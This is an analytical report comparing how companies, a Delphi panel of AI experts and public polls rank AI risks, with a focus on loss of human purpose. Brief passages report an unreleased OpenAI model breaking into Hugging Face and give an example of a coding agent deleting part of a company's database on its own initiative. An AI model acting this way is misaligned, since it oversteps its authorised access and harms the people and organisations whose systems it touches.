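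OpenAI has not done so in public. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Code and a Californian law on advanced AI, covers only the four specified risks. The framework's definition of systemic risk includes a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. These figures are much lower than those in the Preparedness Framework, but the word "incident" fits a cyberattack better than a slow decline in people's sense of purpose. The definition also covers other severe harms, which might include slower ones.

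The Code brought manipulation back into OpenAI's formal risk assessments a year after the company had stopped tracking persuasion. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, while the newer framework addresses specific legal duties. The newer framework treats manipulation in less detail than the other risks. OpenAI describes three tiers of danger for each of the others and estimates their severity and probability. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and expects to rely mainly on measures such as monitoring after release. A company that regulators require to consider a risk still needs a way to measure it before it can set a useful threshold.

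### Should the tests be this narrow?

Narrow tests make it easier to tell when a company has to act. OpenAI designated Astra Critical because, with the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Outside experts can test a claim like that. If companies had to stop when their models made life less meaningful, executives could argue for years about whether that had happened.

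Few people would want OpenAI to decide which jobs give life meaning, or to withhold a good medical translation system from patients to protect interpreters' sense of purpose. A legislature has more legitimate authority to make these decisions, and could pay for retraining or reserve some work for people.

But a measurable threshold has little effect without a firm commitment to act on it. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of its internal safety group. The company also allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, as long as it announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

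The main objection to narrow tests is that they leave no one responsible for slow, diffuse harms. Suppose 20 developers each release a model that contributes to 400 deaths through lost livelihoods and despair. If each developer counts only its own contribution, none reaches a threshold of 1,000 deaths, although together they contribute to 8,000. Each can also truthfully say that employers decided whom to replace. By contrast, if someone engineers a pathogen with a model's help, investigators may be able to trace that help to one model and one company.

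Gaps in company lists can also carry over into laws and research. GovAI says that frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for the EU AI Act and for laws in California and New York. Researchers draw on them too. Chin, for example, chose catastrophic risks that leading companies already test for. A danger that companies found hard to measure may therefore be missing from several lists that look independent.

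Measurability also affects proposals for new limits. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Under the proposal, the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Common benchmarks would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and other evaluations. OpenAI's stated aim of keeping humanity in control of its future is much broader than what these tests measure. Developers could monitor every model perfectly while people gradually lost their influence over the economy and the state, or their sense of purpose.

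A government could make a ministry responsible for slow harms by setting its own thresholds. Its statistical office could ask people the same questions about purpose every year, and the ministry would have to respond if people's reported sense of purpose fell by an agreed amount in places where AI had taken over much of the work. The ministry would not need to prove which company's model was responsible. Like the third applicant's interviews, the survey would have to start before AI took over the work.

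## How experts rank AI risks

A company that draws up its own list of dangers can leave out whatever it finds hard to test. Another approach is to ask a large group of specialists to score a list that somebody else drew up. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this with the 24 MIT subdomains described earlier, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The team, from MIT and the University of Queensland, asked 272 experts how much harm each risk was likely to cause over five years, who was most exposed to it, and who should deal with it. This is the study whose severity scale put a million deaths at the same level as $100 billion of damage.

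The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously in several rounds, see one another's answers between rounds, and may revise their own. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to whoever is most famous. Reading one another's reasons can also clear up disagreements that arise because people understand a question differently. For example, one of the 24 risks is AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals. Two participants disagreed about what counts as a goal, though they may expect the same accidents. One wrote that any harm would come from human values imprinted in a model, which has no goals of its own. The other replied that a coding agent has a goal in the relevant sense if it deletes part of a company's database while working through a checklist it made for itself.

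### Who took part and what they scored

To qualify, people needed two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Most had both. Saeri and colleagues emailed people they had found through conferences, publications and referrals, and asked them to nominate colleagues. They also approached people through professional networks and posted a form where anyone could volunteer. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through nominations, 163 completed the survey. People who already worry about AI are probably more willing to answer three rounds of questions about its dangers, so the panel may be more pessimistic than the field. Of those who gave a region, 79% were in North America or Europe, and only two people were in Africa. Nine panelists worked for the companies that build the most advanced models.

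The rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. Between rounds, participants could see charts of everyone's answers, anonymized comments explaining those answers, and AI-written summaries of the comments. The form kept their earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave a number unchanged.

Participants scored the severity of a risk only if they claimed expertise in it, so the number of experts ranged from 163 for AI systems that nobody can explain to 34 for environmental harm. Among the risks closest to loss of meaning, 127 participants claimed expertise in loss of human agency, 111 in overreliance, and 51 in the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort.

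This rule spares people from guessing about subjects they haven't studied, but it means the ranking compares scores from 24 overlapping panels. If people who study environmental harm tend to give higher scores on any subject than people who study transparency, environmental harm will rank higher than it would if one panel had scored everything. Specialists may also score their own subject higher because worry about it led them into the field.

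For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios, both running to September 2030. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no further protections against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

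The levels are numbered from 1 to 5, so an average can be calculated for each risk. If an expert gives a risk a 10% chance of minor harm, 40% of substantial harm, 30% of severe harm and 20% of catastrophic harm, its mean severity is 3.6.

### The five most severe risks

The table lists the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. The last column gives experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe after mitigation.

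| Risk | What it covers | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI that can deceive, persuade, hack or help design weapons well enough to cause mass harm | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | Developers or states that race and release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People who use AI to build weapons, write malware or cause mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
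| Power centralisation | AI that concentrates power and wealth in a few hands | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | AI that inadvertently spreads incorrect or deceptive claims | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Only 0.05 of a point separates the first risk from the fifth, so the order within the group means very little. The intervals come from bootstrapping, in which a computer repeatedly draws new panels at random from the actual answers and recalculates the average each time. The intervals show how much the result depends on which experts answered. If nearly all the experts were too pessimistic, the intervals could be narrow and still miss the true value.

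The experts' estimates may be too pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. They chose specialists anyway because generalist forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. They sensibly describe the results as summaries of what experts believe.

The averages also don't show how sharply the experts disagreed. A mean of 20% could come from everyone answering 20%, or from half answering 0% and half answering 40%. The experts disagreed most about how likely the catastrophic level was, and they were especially divided over AI that pursues its own goals, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have no historical record to learn from. Some risks, such as cybercrime, do have a record, and it has grown since the survey. An unreleased OpenAI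 model has since broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI has rated a model Critical for cybersecurity for the first time.

Mean severity is a poor measure of expected harm because the levels rise in equal steps from 1 to 5, while the death tolls they represent do not. A risk certain to cause substantial harm, which means at most 99 deaths, would have a mean severity of 3. A risk with a 90% chance of minor harm, with no deaths, and a 10% chance of killing more than a million people would have a mean severity of only 2.3, although its expected deaths would exceed 100,000.

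Experts gave AI that pursues its own goals about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 13% for false information, but of the two, only false information reached the top five by mean severity. MIT's *Severity Rankings*, an interactive version of the results, sorts the risks by their chance of catastrophe by default. That is a better default than mean severity for readers interested in expected harm, but it treats a disaster that kills 1.1 million people the same as one that kills everybody, so it is little help to readers mainly concerned about extinction.

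Two of the top five risks, dangerous capabilities and weapons, may partly reflect the same fear. If an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon, the harm plausibly belongs under both. The researchers distinguish them by whether the harm requires a person to use AI as a weapon, but accept that they overlap in practice. Combining them would free a place in the top five for another risk.

### What "18 of 24" means

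Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by September 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these estimates to conclude that some AI catastrophe is almost certain, since they didn't ask experts for the combined probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.

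The experts' comments show that the risks overlap, so they can't simply be added up. One participant gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe releases, which are listed as separate risks. Another cited a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot as harm from competitive dynamics, while a third discussed suicides linked to chatbots under loss of human agency.

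It was also unclear whether participants should count all the harm in which AI plays a part or only the harm that AI adds. One participant gave the example of a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. The formula works less well for some groups of patients, who are then less likely to receive a transplant and more likely to die waiting. A better blood test exists, but these patients' insurance might not cover it. The participant asked whether to count every death that follows from the formula or compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. The answer affects the ranking because some risks were large before AI. For example, one participant defended a high score for false information by citing the harm that misinformation did during the COVID-19 pandemic, but most of that misinformation spread without chatbots.

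Experts also seem to have read the financial thresholds differently. Catastrophic loss begins at $100 billion, but several comments put the threshold at $20 billion a year, apparently $100 billion divided by the five years of the survey. On that reading, ordinary online fraud could already count as a catastrophe. The researchers had raised the threshold from $10 billion after testing the survey on six experts, because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. Severe loss ends at $10 billion, so the change left a gap, and one participant asked where to put losses that fall in it.

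These ambiguities weaken one of the study's strongest conclusions. The researchers cite the standards that US agencies apply to dams, under which a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable and would probably trigger mandatory protections. The comparison is persuasive for a pandemic that kills a million people but much less so for a loss of $100 billion spread across the world economy, and the published percentages don't separate the two.

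### What experts thought mitigation would achieve

Pragmatic mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk, but five still had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The other 19 each had at least a 5% chance.

Participants mostly attributed the persistence of inequality and concentrated power to economic structures. Companies that develop AI are well placed to capture its benefits, which helps them develop more of it, and safeguards inside a model do not interrupt this cycle.

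The low financial threshold may also help explain the score for inequality and unemployment. One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the $100 billion loss would count as catastrophic. The participant thought this could easily happen in a future where society as a whole was flourishing. The score for environmental harm comes from the smallest panel in the study.

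The order of the risks depends heavily on the measure. Competitive dynamics, for example, ties for first by mean severity, but mitigation cuts its chance of catastrophe from about 17% to 7%, well below the five risks that remain above 10%. It ranks near the top again by the number of percentage points that mitigation removes.

The donor with $100 million should be careful about treating that reduction as a measure of tractability. As Saeri and colleagues explain, a large fall could mean that a risk is easy to reduce, that work on it is already under way, or that it had further to fall. If mitigation halves every risk, one that starts at 20% falls by 10 percentage points, while one that starts at 12% falls by only 6. Measuring proportional reductions would avoid this last problem. On that measure, the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics still falls by more than half, while the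 chance from power centralisation falls by about two-fifths.

A larger problem, which proportions don't solve, is that nobody knows what mitigations the experts were imagining. The instructions described the mitigations in one sentence because the researchers thought a specific budget might mean little even to experts. One participant could have pictured a few safety tests and another an international treaty. Cotton-Barratt's formula divides the benefit by the increase in resources, but here there is no common increase to divide by. A participant who scored overreliance noticed a typical shift of about five percentage points and wondered how much of it came from people's preference for round numbers.

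### How the severity scale treats loss of meaning

Experts judged severity in ten areas: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, publishes the definitions for every severity level.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
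|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
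| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

When a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts were to rate it at the highest level that applied. A risk therefore counts as catastrophic if it could cause catastrophic harm in at least one of the ten areas.

The severity scale has no separate measure for loss of meaning. In the earlier example, AI lowers the life satisfaction of 100 million people by half a point. If they keep their incomes, health and rights, an expert who applies the definitions literally has to rate the harm "negligible". A participant noted that a single legal brief with invented citations could easily cost $10,000, which is enough for the higher rating of "minor".

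The paper's description of its methods mentions wellbeing among the intangible harms the scale covers, so an expert could try to classify loss of purpose under human rights, perhaps by arguing that people have a right to take part in the life of their society. That argument fits someone whom an AI system has excluded from public decisions better than it fits a translator who can vote, speak and move freely but no longer thinks her work matters.

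Some participants found ways to bring in related harms. One who scored loss of human agency wrote that people in certain industries might "lose their sense of belonging and purpose", and that this could contribute to self-harm or harm to others. The loss of purpose could affect the score only if it led to physical harm. Another, when scoring the devaluation of human effort, counted deaths in accidents involving self-driving features, reasoning that these features devalue a driver's attention. Those deaths have little to do with whether people still admire human skill.

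The harm to the million unemployed engineers, by contrast, counts as catastrophic because of the wages they lose. If the government fully replaced those wages, most of their financial loss would disappear and their score would fall sharply, even if they all felt useless. If they stayed in well-paid jobs that had become pointless, they would have no financial loss to score.

The researchers could add wellbeing as an eleventh area and use WELLBYs to set its levels. Over the five years of the survey, the half-point fall among 100 million people is a loss of 250 million WELLBYs. By the earlier conversion, this is equivalent to about 900,000 deaths, which would be severe. If the neutral point is 2 instead of 0, it is equivalent to 1.25 million deaths, which would be catastrophic. The same harm could move from the bottom of the scale to the top, depending on whether wellbeing counts and where we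 put the neutral point.

The researchers can reasonably reply that they had to use some scale. They adapted theirs from existing frameworks for AI harm, and each additional area would have meant more work for people who were already scoring up to 24 risks in two scenarios. They also concede that the levels may not be equivalent across areas. Authoritarian lock-in, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They add that their thresholds may be easier to imagine for security threats than for gradual social and economic change, which could have affected the scores. Loss of meaning is a gradual change, so its score may be among those affected.

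The researchers took more care over the welfare of AI systems, which the ten areas also leave out. Experts were told to adapt the human rights area for that risk and found it difficult, so the researchers left AI welfare out of their main charts and warned readers not to treat its low score as a judgement that it was unimportant. The same warning would be appropriate for the parts of loss of meaning that are scattered among other risks.

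The paper gives separate scores for loss of human agency and the devaluation of human effort only in its charts. According to its written results, neither risk is among the five most severe, so neither can have a mean severity above 3.44 under business as usual. Experts gave each between a 5% and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe after mitigation. Even exact scores would be weak evidence about meaning, because experts had no direct way to count a loss of purpose on the scale.

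The five-year period lowers the score further. If AI takes over most skilled work in 2032, none of the resulting loss of purpose counts. If the loss begins in 2029 and lasts for a generation, only the first year or so counts, whereas most of the deaths from a pandemic in 2029 would fall within the period.

### Eighth by concern, twentieth by severity

The researchers also asked all the experts which of the 24 risks most concerned them over the next five years. Each expert could choose up to three, including risks outside their expertise, and didn't have to use the severity scale. The most popular choices were weapons and cyberattacks (27%), power centralisation (24%), disinformation and influence (22%), loss of consensus reality (22%) and dangerous capabilities (22%). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the most popular choice had only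 about twice the support expected by chance.

Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry more about vivid risks outside their own field, or that they may care about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

The comments support the second explanation to some extent. One participant deliberately passed over likely risks that governments and companies would probably fix, such as data leaks, and instead chose overreliance because it would spread quietly, reinforce itself and become very hard to reverse once institutions depended on it. Another chose loss of human agency, expecting it to be "highly neglected" even though the best chance to prevent the worst outcomes might come within five years. These reasons concern irreversibility, neglectedness and urgency, which the severity question did not cover.

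However, a few comments can't show how most people chose. News stories about people who fall in love with chatbots could also have made overreliance seem more common than it is. Comparing the 111 experts on overreliance with everyone else would be one way to test this. If the experts were just as likely to choose it as a top concern, unfamiliarity would be a poor explanation for its high rank. If the support came mostly from other people, the influence of news stories would be a more plausible explanation.

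The question about concern is closer to the donor's question, because experts could consider whether extra attention would help. But each expert could decide what "concerned" meant, and many probably chose whatever they thought most harmful. The answers are most useful as a check on the severity scores, since a large gap between the two rankings may mean the severity scale missed something.

It still wouldn't reveal how many experts worried about loss of meaning. An expert with that worry would have had to choose among four headings, which were overreliance, loss of agency, the devaluation of human effort, and inequality and unemployment. If a fifth of the panel had this worry and split evenly among the four, each heading would gain only five percentage points, and readers couldn't tell that the gains shared a source.

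### Who should respond

Experts thought that AI users and people affected by AI decisions were the most exposed to harm, with median scores of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. They gave the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues point out that this pattern is normal in other industries. In aviation, for example, passengers die in crashes, but manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing them. Compulsory standards and legal liability give those parties strong reasons to act. Comparable rules for AI are weak or missing, and a developer that slows down for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't.

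Experts agreed most about the most vulnerable groups. The researchers counted a score as a consensus if at least 90% of experts were within one point of the median and enough of them chose the median itself. Of the cases with a median of "extremely vulnerable" (5), 81% met this test, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable" (3). The difference is more impressive because the scale stopped at 5, which left experts only two acceptable answers when the median was 5 but three when it was 3.

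Participants disagreed more about who should protect people from losing their work. One argued that chatbot makers owe nothing to the call-centre workers their products replace, just as solar panel makers are not responsible for coal miners. On this view, the duty belongs to the employers who adopt the technology, and to unions and governments. Others put most of the responsibility on developers. On human agency, one participant raised developers to the highest rating because their design choices determine how much autonomy people keep. Another gave primary responsibility to users because they decide what to delegate.

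Better data wouldn't fully settle this argument. Two people can agree that a developer built a translation model, that an agency used it to replace its translators and that the government did nothing, and still disagree about which of them should act. If developers are responsible, a funder might support campaigns for different products. If employers and governments are, the funder would do better to support work on labour law or programmes in towns that lose jobs.

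Experts in the study also rated how exposed 14 sectors of the economy were. They put information, finance and national security at the top and gave low scores to arts and entertainment, agriculture and manufacturing, and accommodation and food. Under the MIT AI Risk Initiative's definitions, this last category also includes hairdressers, repair shops, civic and social organisations, and religious organisations. One participant objected that civic and religious groups were much more exposed to disinformation than the rest of the category, and another made a similar point about cyberattacks on charities. Identifying threats to institutions that give people a sense of purpose, such as churches, would require scoring them separately from hotels and restaurants.

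### From danger to priority

The study's results mainly concern how dangerous each risk is, although its title refers to prioritisation. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that they didn't ask which mitigations would work, what they would cost or how tractable each risk was. They also didn't ask how much money or how many people were already devoted to each problem. They suggest a separate Delphi study of possible mitigations, which would give funders some of the missing information.

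A funder can still use the results to estimate a problem's importance if it matches a risk on the list. The closest match for the donor's biosecurity proposal is weapons and cyberattacks, with a 21% chance of catastrophe. But that figure also covers malware, autonomous weapons and every other kind of weapon, so the chance that someone uses AI to engineer a deadly virus must be lower, perhaps much lower. The importance of auditing for hidden loyalties is harder to estimate, because that work bears on power centralisation, security vulnerabilities and AI that pursues its own goals, and the study gives no score for their overlap. For the research on purpose, the survey provides no usable estimate of severity. The donor would have to ask experts a new question, with a scale on which a loss of purpose could count as harm even when nobody died or lost money.

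## How the public ranks AI risks

The MIT experts could not directly score a loss of purpose, but pollsters have asked the public about it. In May 2026, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center had Americans choose between two statements. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 64% agreed that AI, by replacing people in most tasks, "will undermine our sense of purpose and meaning in life". The other 36% agreed that AI would free people from most routine tasks, letting them find greater purpose.

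In another large survey, 64% of Americans worried that AI would take jobs. The two surveys asked their questions differently, so the results don't show that the public ranks loss of meaning and unemployment equally. Elon's respondents had to pick one of two statements, so people with no view would split about evenly, whereas people in the jobs survey could leave out any danger that didn't worry them.

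### What the large surveys found

The jobs figure comes from Anthropic (2026), for which the polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents read a list of 20 possible harms, flagged each one that concerned them personally, and rated how worried they were. Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried". Job loss ranked first, followed by cognitive dependency, which means people becoming unable to think for themselves (56%), and misinformation (52%). A rogue AI that destroys civilisation came last at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*. Anthropic sells AI systems and has an interest in the results, but some were unfavourable to the industry, with only 15% of respondents trusting AI companies to make decisions about the technology.

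Job loss was the top fear among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%). Counting everyone who is at least somewhat worried can hide differences in how strongly people feel. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported in September that 53% of Democrats called AI risks in general very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

Chapman University in California asks Americans every year how afraid they are of a long list of things, most of them unrelated to AI. In its 2026 survey, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*, AI "harming the political process" ranked third, behind corrupt officials and another world war. AI "hurting the economy" ranked seventh, and AI replacing people at work and AI harming personal relationships were both lower in the top 25. Popular Science points out that the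 results from third to tenth are too close for their order to be reliable, given a margin of error of plus or minus 3.79 percentage points and a sample of just over 1,200. The results also don't show that the two leading AI fears have grown, because Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) included AI replacing workers, at 49.2%, but neither of those two.

The British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including the United States. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Common fears included lost jobs, loss of human control and misuse.

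### How the question changes the ranking

Rogue AI came last in Anthropic's survey, but most Americans seem to fear something similar when asked about it directly. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

The questions explain some of this difference. Anthropic's respondents had to pick rogue AI from a list of 20 harms, whereas Quinnipiac asked everyone about human survival, and people can easily be "somewhat concerned" about something that could happen. The news may also explain some of it, since between the two surveys OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and the heads of AI companies called for a slower pace. Because both the questions and the timing differed, the results can't show how much each contributed.

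Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming it. More chose humans (52%) than AI agents (33%), so some of the 73% may have been thinking of a person with a weapon.

Jain's (2026) article in the magazine The Argument, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. The title attributes this gap to indifference, but voters might rank issues by what they expect politicians to act on, or might have answered a strange question about extinction casually.

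| What the pollster asked | When | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 20 harms concern you, and how much? (Anthropic) | Nov–Dec 2025 | 27% worried about rogue AI |
| Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? (Jain) | May–June 2026 | 27% said it was likely |
| What are your two top issues? (Jain) | May–June 2026 | 6% named AI |
| How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival? (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Released Sept 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
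| Which concerns you more, humans using AI or autonomous agents? (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Released Sept 2026 | 33% chose agents |

Changing the format of a poll question can reverse a ranking even when nobody's opinion changes. Suppose that 70 out of 100 people worry about AI taking jobs, and that it is the main worry of 20 of them. Only 40 worry about a loss of purpose, but it is the main worry of 30 of them. Pollsters who count everyone who has each worry will rank jobs above purpose, by 70 to 40, while those who ask only for each person's main worry will rank purpose above jobs, by 30 to 20.

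Limiting people's choices also lowers the percentages. If Anthropic had let people choose only three of its 20 harms, the average harm would have received 15%. They could flag as many as they liked, and at least a quarter of them flagged each harm. The MIT experts could choose no more than three risks, and weapons and cyberattacks ranked first with 27%, the same percentage as rogue AI, which ranked last in Anthropic's survey.

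Anthropic limited respondents to three choices when it asked about hopes, and 48% chose curing diseases. The company warns against comparing these numbers with those for fears. Respondents could choose more fears than hopes, so the higher percentage for unemployment doesn't show that Americans fear it more than they hope for cures.

Open questions don't give people a list to choose from. For Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), 1,087 US adults answered aloud in March and April, and analysts transcribed and sorted their answers. The most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss and the erosion of truth. A list of harms would probably have left out lack of regulation, because it is a cause of harm rather than a harm itself. But people answering open questions tend to name whatever they have heard about recently, and the analysts' categories can still hide a concern. In *Most Americans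 think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota says his main concern is the loss of jobs, including his own. He might fear losing his income, his sense of being useful, or both, but an analyst would file his answer under "jobs" in each case.

Ortutay and Sanders reported an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which about eight in ten US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents could call everything important, so a government can't use the near-tie to decide which to fund first.

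Trade-off questions are meant to prevent this. AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) uses an advocacy group's June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, which usually paired each policy with the strongest objection to it. The results depend on who writes the objections, and a group that wants regulation might write weak ones. The institute tried several wordings for some questions and published them all, so readers can check for this. Quinnipiac also included a trade-off, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. But most respondents can't easily picture what they would lose from a slowdown. A question closer to the donor's decision would give respondents $100 to divide among biosecurity, audits for hidden loyalties and work on human purpose.

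### What people say about purpose

Most of these surveys can't rank loss of meaning because the pollsters didn't ask about it. Anthropic doesn't include loss of purpose among the harms it discusses, and it reports that job loss and cognitive dependency were also among the top fears of the 81,000 Claude users it interviewed. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries but concentrates on awareness of AI, concern or excitement about it, and trust in those who regulate it. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) comes a little closer, with about 64% of Americans agreeing that using AI in science and technology would "make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not". But someone can find that distinction hard to draw without feeling that life has lost its meaning, and about 66% also agreed that AI would let humanity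 push beyond its current limits.

That leaves the Elon poll as the most direct evidence. But its two statements differ on more than purpose. The gloomy one describes AI as "replacing" people in most tasks, while the hopeful one describes it as "freeing" them from routine ones. A respondent who expected mass replacement might choose the gloomy statement for that reason alone. Another question in the poll avoids this problem. When asked how confident they were that others would keep their motivation and purpose as AI advances, 46% of respondents were not confident and 15% were.

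On that question, respondents worried slightly less about purpose than about the alternatives. More of them lacked confidence that people would keep thinking critically (55%) or use AI appropriately (50%). In a separate question, 69% expected AI to weaken bonds between people, which is relevant because part of meaning is mattering to others. Rainie and Anderson did not include pandemics or seizures of power in these comparisons, so the results don't show how purpose would rank against them.

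It is also slightly unclear whom the poll represents. Rainie and Anderson describe the respondents as US adults, but a note on each page calls them adult users of language models. If the sample left out people who never use AI, the poll may understate public worry. In Anthropic's survey, 70% of people who didn't use AI feared job losses, compared with 54% of those who used it daily at work.

A bigger uncertainty is whether people fear for themselves. Elon's questions concern "our" purpose and other people's motivation. Thubron's *Americans are using AI more, but fear of job losses is growing* describes a March Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults in which 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people feared it would make their own jobs obsolete. Clearer Thinking, which studies decision-making, found that 55% of its participants were highly concerned about AI's effects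 on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. Only 2.4% were more worried about themselves than about society.

If most respondents to Elon's poll expected other people but not themselves to lose their sense of purpose, the poll could greatly overstate how many people will. The respondents could also be right about society and too optimistic about themselves. Asking the same people about themselves and about society, and asking again five years later, would help show which is true.

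### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

Some critics worry that warnings about extinction make the public forget the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits (SciTechDaily, *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds*, 2025).

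The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but did not distract them from present harms, which still worried them much more. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, that a frightening story pushes other problems out of a reader's mind. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, which a few headlines can't reproduce. The experiments also came before the events of 2026, so the gap between the two kinds of worry may have narrowed since.

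Worry about one danger may not reduce worry about another, but money spent on one can't be spent on the other. The Zurich experiments can't show how to divide the money, which is much of what the debate over present and future harms is about. They also didn't test whether either kind of headline affects concern about a slow loss of purpose.

### Values, legitimacy and probabilities

Marketplace correspondent David Brancaccio suggested using Chapman's results as a priority list for people who want to make the world better. But a fear can be widespread because the danger is likely, vivid or constantly in the news. Chapman's respondents also didn't say how much good more work on each problem would do.

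Anthropic's figures on cognitive dependency show that people who worry about a risk can be less exposed to it than people who don't. Of the 56% who worried about dependency, about a fifth said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable the next day. Of the 44% who didn't worry, about a third said the same. So roughly 11% of the whole sample were both worried and reliant on AI, and 15% were reliant but not worried. Disruption is only a rough sign of dependency, but a funder who went by fear alone would miss more than half of the people who rely on AI most. By the same reasoning, the share of voters who think extinction is likely (27%) is almost no evidence of how probable it is.

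The public has more authority on questions of value. No specialist can discover how many years without purpose are as bad as one early death, or where the neutral point on the life-satisfaction scale lies. Analysts can better justify these judgements by basing them on a careful survey than by making them alone. Respondents would need time and clear examples, since few people have considered such a choice.

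Public opinion also matters to the question of who may decide which AI risks take priority. In Anthropic's survey, 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI, while 43% trusted independent experts. A company that leaves slow harms out of its thresholds can't claim that the public gave it that choice. A government that consulted its citizens would have a better claim, but only for its own country. In Public First's poll, Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about what AI would do to society, and Nigerians the most optimistic.

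The donor could commission a survey of residents in the towns where her third applicant wants to work, asking how they would weigh a lost sense of purpose against lost income or a shorter life. She would still need researchers to estimate how likely AI is to cause each of these.

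## How AI could reduce meaning, and how large the harm would be

Researchers would need to know how AI might take away people's sense of purpose before they could tell the donor how likely that is. Philosophers have proposed several ways it could happen. Some begin with losing a job, while others could affect people who keep their jobs or never had one.

### Losing work and the role that comes with it

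Suppose a port automates its cranes and lays off 300 operators. The government could replace their wages, but *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) explains that people get other things from work too. It draws on a list by Gheaus and Herzog: excellence at a skill, contribution to society, community and recognition. An operator who found all of these at the port would lose them all at once.

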